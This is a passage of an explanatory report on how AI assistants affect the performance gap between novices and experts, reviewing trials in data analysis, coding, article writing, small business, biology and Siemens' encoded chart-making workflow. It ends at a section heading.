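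Results from other experiments are mixed on how much trained analysts gain. *AI assisted teams outperform AI led teams but not human only team* describes a trial in which 288 researchers, in 103 teams, tried to reproduce published social science findings. Teams without AI succeeded 94 percent of the time, and teams that used ChatGPT as an assistant succeeded 91 percent of the time. That suggests a gain of about zero, though a success rate that high without AI left very little room to improve.

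Professionals did gain in a larger experiment, reported in *Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity* (Merali, 2025). It gave more than 500 consultants, data analysts and managers either one of 13 language models or none. Most had at least three years' experience in their field. Expert graders gave their work an average of 3.3 out of 7 without a model and 3.9 with one. BCG's data scientists might well have gained something too. If so, the BCG trial's headline figures understate the gap.

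### A fairer comparison inside the same trial

The BCG trial does contain one comparison in which both sides had the model. Before it began, the consultants rated their own coding ability. The regression results that Wiles and colleagues report for these groups imply the following leads, in points, for competent coders over people who had never coded:

| Task | Lead without ChatGPT | Lead with ChatGPT | Change | 95% range for the change |
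| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Coding | 15.1 | 11.3 | −3.8 | −20 to +13 |
| Statistics | 23.8 | 8.4 | −15.4 | −28 to −3 |
| Prediction | −3.7 | 13.8 | +17.5 | −4 to +39 |

On statistics, ChatGPT removed about two thirds of the gap between the two groups. On coding, both groups gained more than 50 points, so the gap hardly changed. On prediction, the groups scored about the same without ChatGPT, but the competent coders led by about 14 points with it. That lead could be due to chance, but it makes sense because ChatGPT went wrong on this task unless the user guided it.

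Another result is consistent with this. Before the trial, the researchers asked participants which problems GPT-4 could solve. Those who answered accurately gained about 20 points more from ChatGPT on the prediction task than those who answered poorly, but not detectably more on the other two tasks. With this many comparisons, one or two will look significant by chance, so this result is better treated as a hint.

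Sack and colleagues found that, on all three tasks, moderately experienced coders using ChatGPT scored 10 to 20 points higher than novices using it, including on the statistics task, which involved no coding. They think programming teaches people to break a problem into parts that they can check and correct. That may be right, but people who can program have probably also studied more statistics, and the trial did not randomly assign coding experience.

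### No lasting skill, and more misplaced confidence

Afterwards the consultants answered five questions on coding, probability and machine learning without using ChatGPT. Those who had used it for the tasks did no better overall than those who hadn't.

This doesn't show that ChatGPT kept people from learning, because in the group without ChatGPT, people who had just done the coding task were no more likely to answer the coding question correctly than people who had done the other two tasks. Ninety minutes was probably too short for anyone to learn much, and nobody had told the participants there would be a test.

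The researchers also asked the consultants again how likely GPT-4 was to solve each of seven problems. GPT-4 almost never solved four of them, such as finding the best next move in a game of tic-tac-toe. Consultants who had used ChatGPT rated GPT-4's chances on these four 5 to 10 percentage points higher than those who had not. GPT-4 could not draw the word "hello" out of keyboard symbols, but consultants with ChatGPT experience gave it an average chance of about 77 percent, compared with 67 percent among those without.

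They were also more optimistic about one of the three problems that GPT-4 could solve. Using the model seems to have raised their general opinion of it without helping them tell easy problems from hard ones. They had just spent up to three hours doing work they could not have done alone, which may explain their higher opinion.

### Students with the same assistant for a term

Ma and colleagues followed 36 students through a graduate course on data science for product managers in spring 2025. Their backgrounds included finance, journalism, music and computer science. The students worked in Google Colab, an online notebook with a built-in Gemini assistant.

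Students in one class had about 15 minutes for each of four tasks on a table of used cars: cleaning the data, exploring it, fitting a simple predictive model and presenting their findings. Half the class did the first two tasks without Gemini, and the other half did the last two without it. Students with more technical experience scored significantly higher than the others when working without Gemini (p = 0.027), but the difference was not significant when they had it.

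Four homework assignments followed, one every two weeks, on a table of 1,360 video games. Students could now use Gemini as much as they liked. A regression estimated how their grades varied with three kinds of experience, which they had rated themselves:

| Kind of experience | Difference in grade per point of experience | 95% range | p |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Technical (programming, data science and its tools) | +6.09 | 0.3 to 11.9 | 0.041 |
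| Language models | −3.05 | −8.5 to 2.4 | 0.266 |
| Communication | −2.54 | −8.4 to 3.3 | 0.381 |

Each additional point on the technical scale went with a grade about six points higher, although the true difference could be close to zero or nearly twice as large. Neither communication skill nor experience with language models made a detectable difference.

Communication skill may still matter, because self-ratings are a poor measure of it. Half of these students rated themselves at least 4 out of 5, which leaves little variation to compare with grades. *Computer Science Achievement and Writing Skills Predict Vibe Coding Proficiency* (Thorgeirsson, 2026) measured skills directly in 100 students who built software only by describing it to a model. Both writing skill and computer science achievement predicted how well they did.

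### "Not detected" does not mean "closed"

The timed tasks showed no clear gap between experienced students and novices. Gemini may have closed the gap, or the sample may have been too small to reveal it.

If two groups of 18 students have scores with a standard deviation of 15 points, the standard error of the difference between their averages is 15 × √(2/18) = 5 points. A gap of 11.5 points gives p = 0.03, and a gap of 9 points gives p = 0.08. So if the model reduced the gap from 11.5 points to 9, the first gap would be statistically significant and the second would not, even though more than three quarters of the gap remained. If the true gap were 10 points both times, a test of this size would fail to detect it about half the time.

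With 36 students, it is hard to show that the model narrowed the gap or closed it. To show that the gap narrowed, researchers have to test the difference between the gap with the model and the gap without it, and that difference is less certain than either gap alone. To show that the gap closed, they need an estimate of the remaining gap that is close to zero and has a narrow margin of error.

Everyone doing the homework had Gemini, so the grades show that a gap remained with the model but not how large the gap would have been without it.

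### Why the two studies seem to disagree

BCG's headline result compares novices who had a model with experts who didn't, which normally gives a smaller gap than comparing people who all had one, as the homework study does. Among people who had a model, the two studies agree fairly well. Competent coders at BCG scored roughly 8 to 14 points higher than people who had never coded, and experienced students got better grades than less experienced ones.

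Time may be another reason. People with only 15 minutes can do little more than accept the model's first workable answer, so they all hand in similar work. A student who can see what is wrong with that answer can fix it if given two weeks. Ma and colleagues suggest that time pressure may offset the advantage of experience, but they did not test this separately. The two-week homework also used different data, went into more depth and came after several lectures.

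### How experienced students and novices used Gemini

To explain the grades, Ma and colleagues studied logs of 28 students' work on the class tasks and the first two homework assignments. Experienced students and novices used AI about equally often, in around 36 percent of steps. But when they ran into trouble and turned to Gemini, experienced students asked for explanations more often than novices did. Experienced students also tended to ask for plans and improvements before anything had gone wrong, while novices mostly asked for these once they were stuck.

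Experienced students succeeded in 90 percent of the steps where they used Gemini to write or edit code, and novices succeeded in 79 percent. The best prompts came mainly from experienced students with high grades. Their prompts had twice as many of the features the researchers looked for: a clear instruction, the necessary context and a large task broken into parts. Weaker prompts included "fix it" and pasted output with no request.

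Python's KeyError shows the difference particularly well. Python stops with this error when code refers to a column that does not exist. Gemini in Colab could not read the column names in a student's table, so it often guessed them. Wrong guesses were especially likely with the video-game table because several of its column names began with a hash sign.

One experienced student got this error for "total_players". The student wondered aloud what the column was really called, displayed the first few rows of the table, copied "#total_players" into the code and carried on. Another told Gemini that the column was "current_players", which was also wrong. When the error came back, the student noticed the missing hash sign and gave Gemini the exact name.

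A novice working on the car data got the same kind of error for "price". The student pressed the "Explain error" button and accepted the suggestion "Price", which worked. The student then did the same for other columns, including "Interior Color", which the table did not contain. The errors accumulated until the student abandoned the cleaning. Another novice told Gemini not to use columns that don't exist and pasted in the error message. After rewording the request several times, the student gave up and moved to a different question.

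All four began with a wrong column name, so experience did not prevent the mistake. The second novice diagnosed it correctly, but telling Gemini to use only real columns did not tell it which columns were real. The names were in the first row of the table, and reading them took no programming skill. The first novice was also unlucky in a way, because the button worked the first time and so seemed reliable.

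These cases illustrate the pattern but don't show how common it was. The percentages are also uncertain because a language model, Claude Sonnet 4, labeled the logs. One researcher checked a tenth of the labels and found that 75 percent were correct overall, as were 81 percent of the labels for whether a step succeeded. Random mistakes would usually make a real difference look smaller. But if Claude was more likely to mislabel a step as a failure when the prompt was vague, the novices would look worse than they were. "Novice" means only that a student's self-rated technical experience was in the lower half of the class.

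Experience makes less difference to how people say they work. *How Researchers Use and Verify AI Coding Assistants* (2026) found that, among 463 researchers, neither reported uses of AI nor reported ways of checking it varied substantially with years of programming. But of two people who say they inspect the output, one may notice far more than the other. The survey did find that less experienced programmers tended to use AI for tasks they were less sure they could do alone, which are also the tasks whose results they are least able to judge.

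### What training in AI use changed

Between the class tasks and the homework, the instructor gave a 90-minute demonstration of how to clean the car data with Gemini. It covered how to write a clear prompt, which parts of the notebook Gemini could see, and when to ask for a plan, an explanation or code.

Ma and colleagues then compared how often students took an opportunity to use AI well with how often they missed one. For prompt quality, the share of opportunities students took rose by an average of 30 percent, and after the demonstration they missed only about 20 percent. They also got further through their work before it stalled. Checking improved much less, and even after the demonstration students took fewer than half of the opportunities to have Gemini criticise a result or explain its code or an error.

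Some misunderstandings also persisted. The instructor had shown Gemini failing because it lacked context, but many students still assumed that it had access to their table. One student who wanted labels on a pie chart got an error, pressed the "Explain error" button without success, and concluded that "it either do the label or a pie".

The demonstration probably explains only part of the improvement in prompts. By then students also had regular lectures and two weeks for each assignment instead of 15 minutes for each task, and there was no comparison group that missed the demonstration. Even with this extra help, students still did poorly at checking answers. People can learn to write clear prompts by copying an instructor, but judging an answer takes knowledge of data and statistics, and Ma and colleagues think it needs guided practice with feedback.

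The BCG trial can't separate the effect of training from the effect of the model, because everyone who had ChatGPT also had the lesson. A smaller trial offers tentative but more discouraging evidence. In *Generative Artificial Intelligence for Data Analysis*, Dhokotera, Joubert and colleagues gave 30 students and staff at a Swiss public health institute 45 minutes to analyse a simulated health survey. Half used ordinary statistical software with ChatGPT's help, and half did the whole analysis inside ChatGPT. All had taken courses in epidemiology and statistics or had equivalent experience.

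Before the trial, the researchers offered everyone a one-hour session on using ChatGPT for data analysis. Those who attended scored about 4 points lower, out of 17, than those who did not. The researchers don't conclude that the session did harm, because people chose whether to attend and less confident people may have been more likely to go. Still, the short prompting overview in Dell'Acqua and colleagues' brand task was also associated with worse results.

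In the same trial, even trained people mostly made mistakes serious enough to make their results wrong. Only four of the 15 who used statistical software and one of the 15 who worked entirely in ChatGPT made no such mistakes. The two groups' average scores were similar (8.5 and 9.4), partly because the ChatGPT group made better charts.

In one recurring mistake, ChatGPT presented the logarithm of an odds ratio, which the software calculates first, as the odds ratio itself. An odds ratio above 1 for smoking and a disease means that smokers have higher odds of the disease. If the logarithm is 0.7, the odds ratio is e^0.7, or about 2. Someone who mistakes 0.7 for the odds ratio will report that smokers have 30 percent lower odds of disease when their odds are about twice as high. One participant noticed the mistake because ChatGPT described a number below 1 as being above 1. Participants with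 more statistical knowledge seemed better at correcting such errors, but the trial was too small to measure how much skill mattered.

### Stronger models and agents

The models in these trials are old. The Colab assistant was probably Gemini 1.5 Flash or 2.0 Flash, and BCG's consultants used the early 2024 version of GPT-4. Models can now do much more of the work alone. In *Benchmarking AI Performance on End-to-End Data Science Projects*, Hughes and Alexander (2026) gave seven models an undergraduate assignment to take public data from the City of Toronto, clean and test it, and write a short paper about it. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 85 percent and GPT-5.2 scored 82, just above the line between a B+ and an A−. GPT-4o, released shortly after the BCG trial, scored 32.

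The researchers guided the models by splitting the job into steps, and they graded only five projects from each model. Even so, a novice who handed in the best models' work unchanged would now do about as well as a good undergraduate. The models were weaker at explaining how something in the world becomes an entry in a dataset. At the clinics, this includes how staff record a late cancellation, which the manager knows and has to tell the model.

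Better models may not improve people's work as much as these scores suggest. Merali found that each year of progress in models cut the time people took by about 8 percent. The quality of the models' own work rose with the computing power used to train them, but the quality of what people produced with them stayed flat. Merali concludes that people stop once the work seems good enough. The experiment may have encouraged this by paying the same bonus for a grade of 5 as for a 7. Participants used text-only chatbots with few tools, so the result may not hold for agents that open files and run code.

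Agents should make the missing-column error rarer, because they can look up column names. But users still have to follow what an agent has done. For *MUSE*, Chen, Tong and colleagues (2026) interviewed seven data scientists who used AI coding tools. Most struggled to tell from the tools' logs what was happening, and some relied on the tool unless its output looked wrong. The researchers then built a system that summarised an agent's logs and flagged suspicious steps, and it helped people finish faster and feel more confident. But the study had only 15 participants in three groups, too few to show whether the system helped novices more than experts.

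No published trial seems to have compared data analyses by novices and experts using the same current agent. The nearest evidence comes from web programming. In *(Im)Paired Programming* (Balepur, Baumler and colleagues, 2026), 54 computer science students built a small game. Some used an agent that edited their code directly, and the others used a chatbot that offered only short, generic snippets. The study measured their skill with a quiz beforehand instead of relying on self-ratings.

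More skilled students built more accurate games with the chatbot, but skill didn't predict accuracy with the agent because nearly everyone who used it scored highly. The researchers also asked students about the code they had just submitted, and in both groups the more skilled students understood it better.

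## Where the gap narrows or widens in coding, writing, business and biology

Researchers have far more data on people using current agents for programming than for data analysis. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) covers about 400,000 sessions in which some 235,000 people used Claude Code, the company's coding agent, between October 2025 and April 2026. By the end of that period, about a fifth of the sessions were for analysing data or writing documents.

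### Expertise and success in Claude Code

A language model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, used the transcript of each session to rate the user's expertise at the task on a five-point scale from novice to expert. The rating depended on how precise the user's directions were, what the user asked Claude to verify, and whether the user or Claude made most of the corrections. An accountant who has never used Python can count as an expert by telling Claude exactly which bookkeeping rules a script has to enforce and noticing the case it gets wrong.

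The same model judged whether users achieved what they set out to do. Anthropic calls a success "verified" if the transcript also contains at least one piece of hard evidence, such as passing tests, code saved to the project's history or the user's explicit confirmation. A session is "in trouble" if it shows clear evidence of a problem, such as an error or several attempts at the same thing.

| | Novice | Intermediate and above |
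| --- | --- | --- |
| Verified success | 15% | 28–33% |
| At least partial success | 77% | 91–92% |
| Verified success, sessions in trouble | 4% | 15% (experts) |
| At least partial success, sessions in trouble | 60% | 80–81% |
| Gave up without any code, sessions in trouble | 19% | 5–7% |

Most of the difference is between novices and intermediate users, so a working knowledge of the task seems to bring most of the benefit.

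Experts might do better because they choose easier jobs, or because they used Claude Code more in the spring, when the models were better. To reduce these problems, Anthropic compared sessions with the same kind of work, subject, month and estimated value, from people in the same broad occupational group (software or anything else). Such controls can change a result a lot. In the raw data, an expert's instruction typically set off about 12 actions by Claude and a novice's about five, a difference of 140 percent. With similar controls, each step up the expertise scale goes with 9 percent more actions, or about 41 percent over the four steps from novice to expert. Most of the raw difference probably comes from the jobs that experts bring. The controls can't remove differences that nobody measured, such as how well organised a project was beforehand.

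The main weakness is that one model rated both expertise and success from the same transcript. Suppose 60 percent of sessions succeed regardless of the user's skill, but users who look like experts run tests or confirm the result in half of their successful sessions, and users who look like novices do so in a quarter. Verified success would then be 30 percent for experts and 15 percent for novices, about what Anthropic found, even though both groups succeeded equally often.

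That can't be the whole explanation, because partial success doesn't require hard evidence and novices still did worse on it. But the ratings could also affect each other in another way, because a session in which Claude keeps correcting the user looks both like a novice's and like one that is going badly. Anthropic checked its ratings against automatic logs and a stronger model, but considered many sessions too long and complex for people to label reliably. Testing users' skill beforehand, as the web-programming study did with a quiz, would avoid the problem.

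The comparison of troubled sessions may understate the value of expertise, because experts got into trouble less often, and when they did, their work was worth about twice as much on average and was probably harder.

Occupation mattered much less than rated expertise. People in software-related jobs reached verified success in 30 percent of their sessions and everyone else in 26 percent. Among sessions that produced code, the figures were 34 and 29 percent, and all ten of the largest occupational groups came within seven points of the software group. Managers did best, although they may be more likely to tell Claude when they have what they wanted. The comparison by occupation is less circular than the one by expertise, since the model inferred occupation from things like file names and vocabulary. However, lawyers and others outside software who choose to use a coding agent are probably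 not typical of their occupations.

Experience with the model itself may help a little. In its March report on learning curves, Anthropic (2026) found that people who had signed up for Claude at least six months earlier were about 5 percentage points more likely than newer users to have a successful conversation. The difference was about 3 points within the same narrow task, and about 4 after further controls for model, country and type of use. Claude again judged whether conversations succeeded. People who got poor results may also have left before six months, and early adopters may have been more skilled from the start. The homework study of 36 students was too small to detect a difference of this size.

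### Planning and writing an article

Anthropic's data come from people who chose their own tasks. In *The GenAI Wall Effect*, Vendraminelli, DosSantos and colleagues (2025) gave the same work to 78 employees of IG, a British financial company, from three occupations. According to Rand's *Gen AI Boosts Productivity, But Can't Turn Novices Into Experts* (2026), 12 were web analysts who regularly wrote articles for the firm's site, 26 were marketing specialists, and 40 were technology specialists such as developers and data scientists. Each person planned and then wrote an article, and the researchers randomly gave some of them the company's own AI tools.

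IG executives graded the results from 1 to 5. Harvard Business Review's *Gen AI Won’t Make Your Employees Experts* (2026) gives these averages:

| | Planning without AI | Planning with AI | Writing with AI |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Web analysts | 3.82 | 4.12 | 3.96 |
| Marketing specialists | 3.04 | 4.18 | 3.92 |
| Technology specialists | 3.02 | 4.05 | 3.38 |

On planning, the web analysts gained 0.30 points and the technologists 1.03, so the gap between them fell from 0.80 to 0.07. On writing, the marketers came very close to the web analysts, but the technologists were more than half a point behind. AI hardly changed the technologists' writing grade, which was 3.42 without it. (Rand gives 3.42 as their grade *with* AI, but the shortfall is about the same either way.)

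Across all participants, AI cut planning time from about 63 minutes to 23 and writing time from 87 minutes to 22. A manager who only needed an article of the technologists' usual quality might be happy with that.

*Hitting the 'GenAI wall'* (Candelon and Bojinov, 2026), co-written by one of the researchers, uses interviews to explain the technologists' grades. The technologists treated the article like technical documentation. They cut what they saw as marketing spin, made the text too short to do well in search results, and removed the lines inviting readers to act. One data scientist admitted to adding "random stuff" to make the article sound more like marketing. The marketers knew what such an article was for, so they could tell which parts of the draft to keep.

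This account is plausible, but grading the AI's unedited draft would test it better. A score of 3.9 would mean the technologists made the draft worse, while a 3.3 would mean they improved it slightly and the marketers improved it a lot. The grades also reflect IG's taste, and readers who like short, direct articles might have preferred the technologists' versions.

The groups were also small. If half of each group had AI and the grades had a standard deviation of 0.6, the standard error of the difference between web analysts and marketers would be about 0.3 points, so the true difference could be half a point in either direction. Under the same assumptions, the technologists' shortfall is only about twice its standard error.

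### Business advice in Kenya and a business email in Argentina

Two experiments on business problems had opposite results. The first, *The Uneven Impact of Generative AI on Entrepreneurial Performance* (Otis, Clarke and colleagues, 2024), studied 640 owners of small Kenyan businesses, from poultry farms to fast-food stalls. The researchers randomly gave some owners a GPT-4 assistant that answered questions over WhatsApp, and gave the others business training guides, which hardly anyone seems to have used. They then tracked revenue and profit for two months.

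The researchers found no clear average effect. The published version, *The Uneven Impact of Generative Artificial Intelligence on Entrepreneurial Performance*, reports that the assistant made performance nearly 10 percent worse for owners whose businesses had been doing poorly, and may have made it over 15 percent better for those whose businesses had been doing well. Averaging the two halves gives a gain of only two or three percent. Regression to the mean doesn't explain the split, because the researchers compared weak businesses that had the assistant with weak businesses that didn't.

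Stronger and weaker owners asked similar questions and got similar advice, and the difference in their results seems to have come from which advice they followed. The assistant offered three to five suggestions per question, and the average owner received nearly two dozen. Weaker owners tended to pick generic ones like lowering prices or advertising more, which can easily cost more than they bring in. Stronger owners found changes that suited their business, such as another source of power during blackouts or a new detergent for a car wash.

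Otis and colleagues describe this analysis of the messages and survey answers as exploratory. Past profits also measure judgment imperfectly, because an owner with a profitable business may simply have had the money to follow better advice.

The least skilled gained most in the second experiment, reported in *Does generative AI narrow education-based productivity gaps?* In it, 1,174 adults in Argentina answered an email from an imaginary boss about a problem at a café, a food delivery service or an appliance shop. They had to find the cause in a report with text, a table and a figure, then propose a solution. This task is fairly close to the interpretation stage of a data analysis. Some had an assistant built on GPT-4.1 that already had the report.

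The assistant raised the less educated group's average score by 1.242 standard deviations and the more educated group's by 0.834, which narrowed the gap between them from 0.548 to 0.139. These figures use the standard deviation of the less educated group's unaided scores. Scores still varied among people who had the assistant, so the gap probably didn't narrow because people reached the maximum score. A language model graded the answers, and two economics students who graded a tenth of them by hand mostly agreed with its grades.

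Everyone then answered a few questions about the same problem without AI. Less educated people who had used the assistant did slightly better (by 0.171 standard deviations) than those who hadn't, but remained 0.200 standard deviations behind more educated people who had used it. People who relied heavily on the assistant did well on the main task even if they put in little effort themselves, but their follow-up answers were much better only if they had also worked at the problem.

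### Biology on paper and in the laboratory

Two biology studies from February 2026 gave models only to novices, so neither measured a change in the gap. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) used eight sets of written and computer tasks. Ten people without a science background did the written tasks, alternating between internet access alone and internet access plus several leading models of mid-2025. Another 47 people, who had programming experience, did the computer tasks, usually one each, with or without the models.

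With the models, accuracy rose about three and a half times, from about 5 percent to just over 17 percent. Zhang and colleagues describe this as 4.16 times more accurate, but that figure is an odds ratio.

Novices with models also outscored experts on three of the four tests that had expert results. The experts worked without a model and had only 15 to 30 minutes per question, and this kind of comparison makes a gap look smaller than it is.

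Models working alone often beat novices using them. On one test the models scored 49.2 percent and the assisted novices 25.3, and on another the scores were 60.5 and 42.2. Some of these comparisons are slightly unfair to the novices because they use the best-scoring model, which no user could have identified in advance. The novices clearly beat the models on one test, scoring 27.8 percent against 21.1 for the best model, but some participants had found questions from that test online.

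Most of the novices tried to verify the models' answers, but those who deferred to them more tended to do better. This fits the earlier calculation, in which checking made a novice less accurate.

In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 153 people with little laboratory experience to work in a real laboratory with either the internet alone or the internet plus leading models. The trial ran for 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks. Four of the 77 people with models (5.2 percent) completed the main sequence of tasks, compared with five of the 76 without (6.6 percent).

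There were only nine successes in total, so the study could have detected only a very large effect. There were signs of a smaller benefit, as the group with models was ahead at 21 of the 22 intermediate steps tracked. A pooled analysis also suggests that models made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. Over the eight weeks, people with models came to think the models helped them less, while people without them increasingly thought that models would have helped. Both groups rated YouTube as their most useful resource.

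The two studies had different tasks and participants, so their results do not allow a clean comparison of written and laboratory work. Still, a novice can copy a model's answer into a written test, but in the laboratory they have to carry out the instructions themselves.

### Does distance from the user's own field explain the gap?

In *Automation Experiments and Inequality* (2025), Benzell and Myers list ten studies of AI at work. Weaker workers gained more in seven of them, including studies of legal work, consulting, coding and customer support. Stronger workers gained more in the other three, on investment analysis, entrepreneurship and debating. Results also differ within coding. A study of more than 160,000 software developers, cited in *Does generative AI narrow education-based productivity gaps?*, found that the gains went mainly to experienced developers.

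Vendraminelli and colleagues attribute the gap partly to "knowledge distance", or how far the task is from what a person already knows. This fits the writing grades at IG and also the BCG trial, where consultants without programming experience already knew what clean data should look like.

But distance made almost no difference to planning the article, where the technologists caught up. Distance also can't easily explain the Kenya result, because the owners were asking about their own businesses. Saying that the weaker owners were further from knowing how to run a business would only restate that they had less skill.

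The Claude Code data suggest that a job title is a poor measure of how well a user's expertise fits a task. An accountant directing the writing of a bookkeeping script may know little about programming but understands the problem the script has to solve very well.

### Does it depend on how easily users can check the output?

Much code can be tested automatically, which may help explain why people outside software jobs got results so close to those of professionals when using Claude Code. Participants in the medical trial had no such test and could barely tell good suggestions from bad ones. A business owner who lowers prices may wait weeks for a result and still can't be sure whether the lower price or a rainy month caused it.

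A novice can see that something is wrong and still not know how to fix it. In the troubled Claude Code sessions, an error message or failed test was often visible, but novices still reached verified success only 4 percent of the time. A laboratory experiment can also fail visibly and leave the novice unsure what to change.

The reliance formula from the section on checking helps separate finding errors from fixing them. With a model that is right 80 percent of the time, the invented expert in that section led the novice by 12.6 points. Suppose both can now use a perfect test to identify the wrong answers. The expert still solves 80 percent of the rejected cases and the novice 30 percent, so the expert's accuracy is 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.96 and the novice's is 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.86. Perfect error detection helps both but narrows the gap only to 10 points, because the expert is still better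 at fixing the errors.

### Does it depend on how much users have to choose?

This explanation fits most of the cases. In Argentina, the assistant already had the report, which contained everything needed to answer the boss's three questions. Users had few decisions to make, and the gap shrank by three quarters. In Kenya, owners had to choose from nearly two dozen suggestions, some of them harmful, and the gap grew. The technologists fell behind only when writing articles, which takes many small decisions about tone and emphasis, and not when planning them, which mostly means filling in a familiar template.

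In Claude Code, users made about 70 percent of the decisions about what to do, and Claude made about 80 percent of the decisions about how to do it. That division would favour someone who understands the problem over someone who only knows the programming language.

Choosing seems to matter most when users have information that the model lacks. A car wash owner, for example, may know which detergent customers keep asking for. The novices in the written biology tests had little such knowledge to add, which may be why their judgment so often made the results worse.

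The weakness of this explanation is that tasks with more choices also tend to be harder and less predictable. A direct test would keep the task the same and vary the number of choices, for instance by giving some Kenyan owners one carefully selected suggestion and others the usual long list.

*Generative AI and the Productivity Divide* reports a similar result. Students taught themselves how language models work for at least three hours a day over three days. Some of the novices who studied with ChatGPT also got a map of the essential topics and the order in which to learn them, so they didn't have to decide what to study next. The map reduced the spread in their results. But this was a learning task, and a smaller spread among novices doesn't show that they caught up with more advanced students.

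### Does the gap close as models improve?

A better model doesn't necessarily keep narrowing the gap. Benzell and Myers show why with a model of a job made up of two tasks. In its simplest version, a worker's output is

Y = √(L₁ × L₂)

where L₁ and L₂ are the worker's skills at the two tasks. If AI can do the first task at level A, the worker uses it whenever A is higher than L₁, and A then replaces L₁ in the formula.

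Suppose the tasks are coding and interpretation. An expert has a skill of 9 at both and a novice has 4 at both. AI can only do the coding:

| AI's level at coding | Expert's output | Novice's output | Gap |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No AI | 9 | 4 | 5 |
| 9 | 9 | 6 | 3 |
| 16 | 12 | 8 | 4 |
| 36 | 18 | 12 | 6 |

At first only the novice benefits, because the AI is no better at coding than the expert. Once it is better than both of them, they code equally well, but the expert gains more from each further improvement because they are better at interpretation. The gap in points therefore shrinks and then grows beyond its original size. The ratio of the expert's output to the novice's, however, falls from 2.25 to 1.5 and stays there.

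The gap can also widen from the start if the stronger worker is worse at the task the AI takes over. For example, a clinic manager might have a skill of 16 at interpretation and 4 at coding, while a newly hired programmer has 4 at interpretation and 9 at coding. Their outputs are 8 and 6. An AI that codes at level 9 raises the manager's output to 12, while the programmer's stays at 6, so the gap grows from 2 to 6. This may partly describe what happens when people with domain expertise but little technical experience start using a coding agent.

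In this simple model, the gap disappears completely only if AI surpasses both workers at every task on which their abilities differ. Benzell and Myers find that balanced improvement across tasks is the shortest path to that point, so uneven ability could keep a gap open even as models improve on average.

They also assume that people know when the AI is better than they are and use it only then. This clearly wasn't true of the biology novices who scored below the models, or of the Kenyan owners who followed harmful advice. A more capable model would help such users only if they also learned when to accept its work unchanged.

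There is still little evidence on how these gaps change over time. Over the seven months, success rates in Claude Code rose for people in software jobs and for everyone else, but the five-point gap between them in sessions that produced code stayed the same. Anthropic suggests that if expertise comes to matter less for success, models may be starting to supply the judgment that users now bring. Giving the same tasks to the same kinds of people with each new model would make this easier to establish, because Claude Code's users and their work are also changing.

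## Turning expert practice into a system

Some of what experts add to an analysis is the same every time. A senior analyst at the clinics might always remove repeated reminder messages before joining the phone log to the appointments, and ask how each clinic records late cancellations. If someone builds these habits into the software that novices use, the novices don't have to know them. The result is an encoded workflow, an expert's way of doing a task expressed as rules, instructions, code or guided steps.

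### How Siemens encoded two experts' rules

Ulan uulu, Kulyabin and colleagues (2026) describe in *How to Build AI Agents by Augmenting LLMs* how they built an encoded workflow at the engineering company Siemens. One of the company's programs searches for good product designs, such as a light, strong car battery, by simulating one design after another. Users then need to chart the results, and many take several attempts to find a useful chart or ask an expert.

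The first step is to choose the task. Making good charts was a suitable one because it took up experts' time. Anthropic's *The Complete Guide to Building Skill for Claude* suggests asking what a user wants to accomplish, then which steps, tools and domain knowledge this requires. Building a workflow for a rare task seldom saves more time than it takes. If a workflow takes 20 hours to build and test, and each use saves half an hour, it takes 40 uses to recover that time.

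The second step is to find out what experts do. The researchers interviewed two experts, one on the simulation software and one on chart design, separately for 60 to 90 minutes each. They asked the experts to describe how they normally made a chart and to talk through example tasks.

The simulation expert's first rule was to check convergence. A search has converged when further simulations would hardly change its best results. Before that point, the "best" design may only be the best so far. The chart expert gave rules for history plots, which show how results change during the search. Such a plot should mark the best design, show at most two quantities, and use solid lines for converged quantities and dashed lines for the rest.

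Third, the builders separate fixed rules, which a program can apply to new data without further advice, from matters of judgment. The convergence check became a Python function, and chart design became guidance in the model's prompt. Ulan uulu and colleagues argue that design knowledge depends too much on context to reduce to simple rules. That is plausible for choosing which designs to highlight, but a program could easily count the lines on a chart or make the unconverged ones dashed.

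Fourth, they write it all down in a form the system can use. At Siemens, a classifier sorts each request and runs the relevant functions, which produce a report on the data. The language model then generates the chart code from the report, the design guidance, the user's request, and some code examples and manual pages.

The last two steps are testing and revision. The first charts were uninformative and had visual flaws, so the researchers collected more rules for the three most common chart types. Anthropic's *Skill authoring best practices* recommends testing before writing many instructions. The builder runs the model without new instructions, notes where it fails, makes three test cases from those failures, and then writes just enough instructions to pass them.

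Three cases are a reasonable start but weak evidence of reliability. A system that passes all three could still fail 63 percent of the time, by the formula used earlier for cases with known answers.

### What the Siemens scores show

Twelve people rated charts from the finished agent and from a simpler system on a scale from 0 to 3. The simpler system could retrieve code examples but had none of the experts' rules.

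| Chart | Without the rules | With the rules |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Battery, radial chart | 0.75 | 2.75 |
| Battery, relation between quantities | 1.17 | 2.00 |
| Battery, history plot | 0.50 | 2.75 |
| Electric motor, history plot | 0.42 | 3.00 |
| Suspension arm, relation between quantities | 1.42 | 2.50 |
| **Average** | **0.85** | **2.60** |

Ulan uulu and colleagues report this as a 206 percent improvement, but the 1.75-point lead is easier to interpret because percentage gains become very large when the starting score is close to zero.

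Each system received 60 ratings, but for only five charts. If the charts were a random sample of requests, the 95 percent margin of error around the 1.75 points would be about 0.9, so chance would be an unlikely explanation. But the researchers picked the five from a larger number of tests, although they describe them as representative. The raters included simulation specialists, but also engineers from other fields and a business economist with a year of Python experience.

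The weak baseline probably explains much of the lead. In both history plots, the system without the rules drew 14 quantities on an axis so long that the chart was useless. A one-sentence instruction to plot only two related quantities might have fixed most of this. The scores are therefore good evidence that the experts' rules helped, but they can't show whether the classifier or the convergence code was necessary. The researchers say neither code nor guidance was enough alone, but they give no scores for versions with only one.

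The researchers also conclude that the agent lets non-experts produce expert-level charts, but they have much less evidence for this. One mechanical engineer with a year of simulation experience tried the agent after a 30-minute introduction, and one chart expert assessed the results. The researchers report no scores for human experts' charts on the same scale.

Their written comparisons are mixed. The agent made a better history plot than an engineer, who had used solid lines for everything. But an expert's chart of battery designs drew attention to a cheap steel option among lighter aluminium ones, and the agent's version was less insightful. On the radial chart, the expert showed how an unusual design differed from the others, while the agent had no way to detect such designs.

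### What each form can enforce

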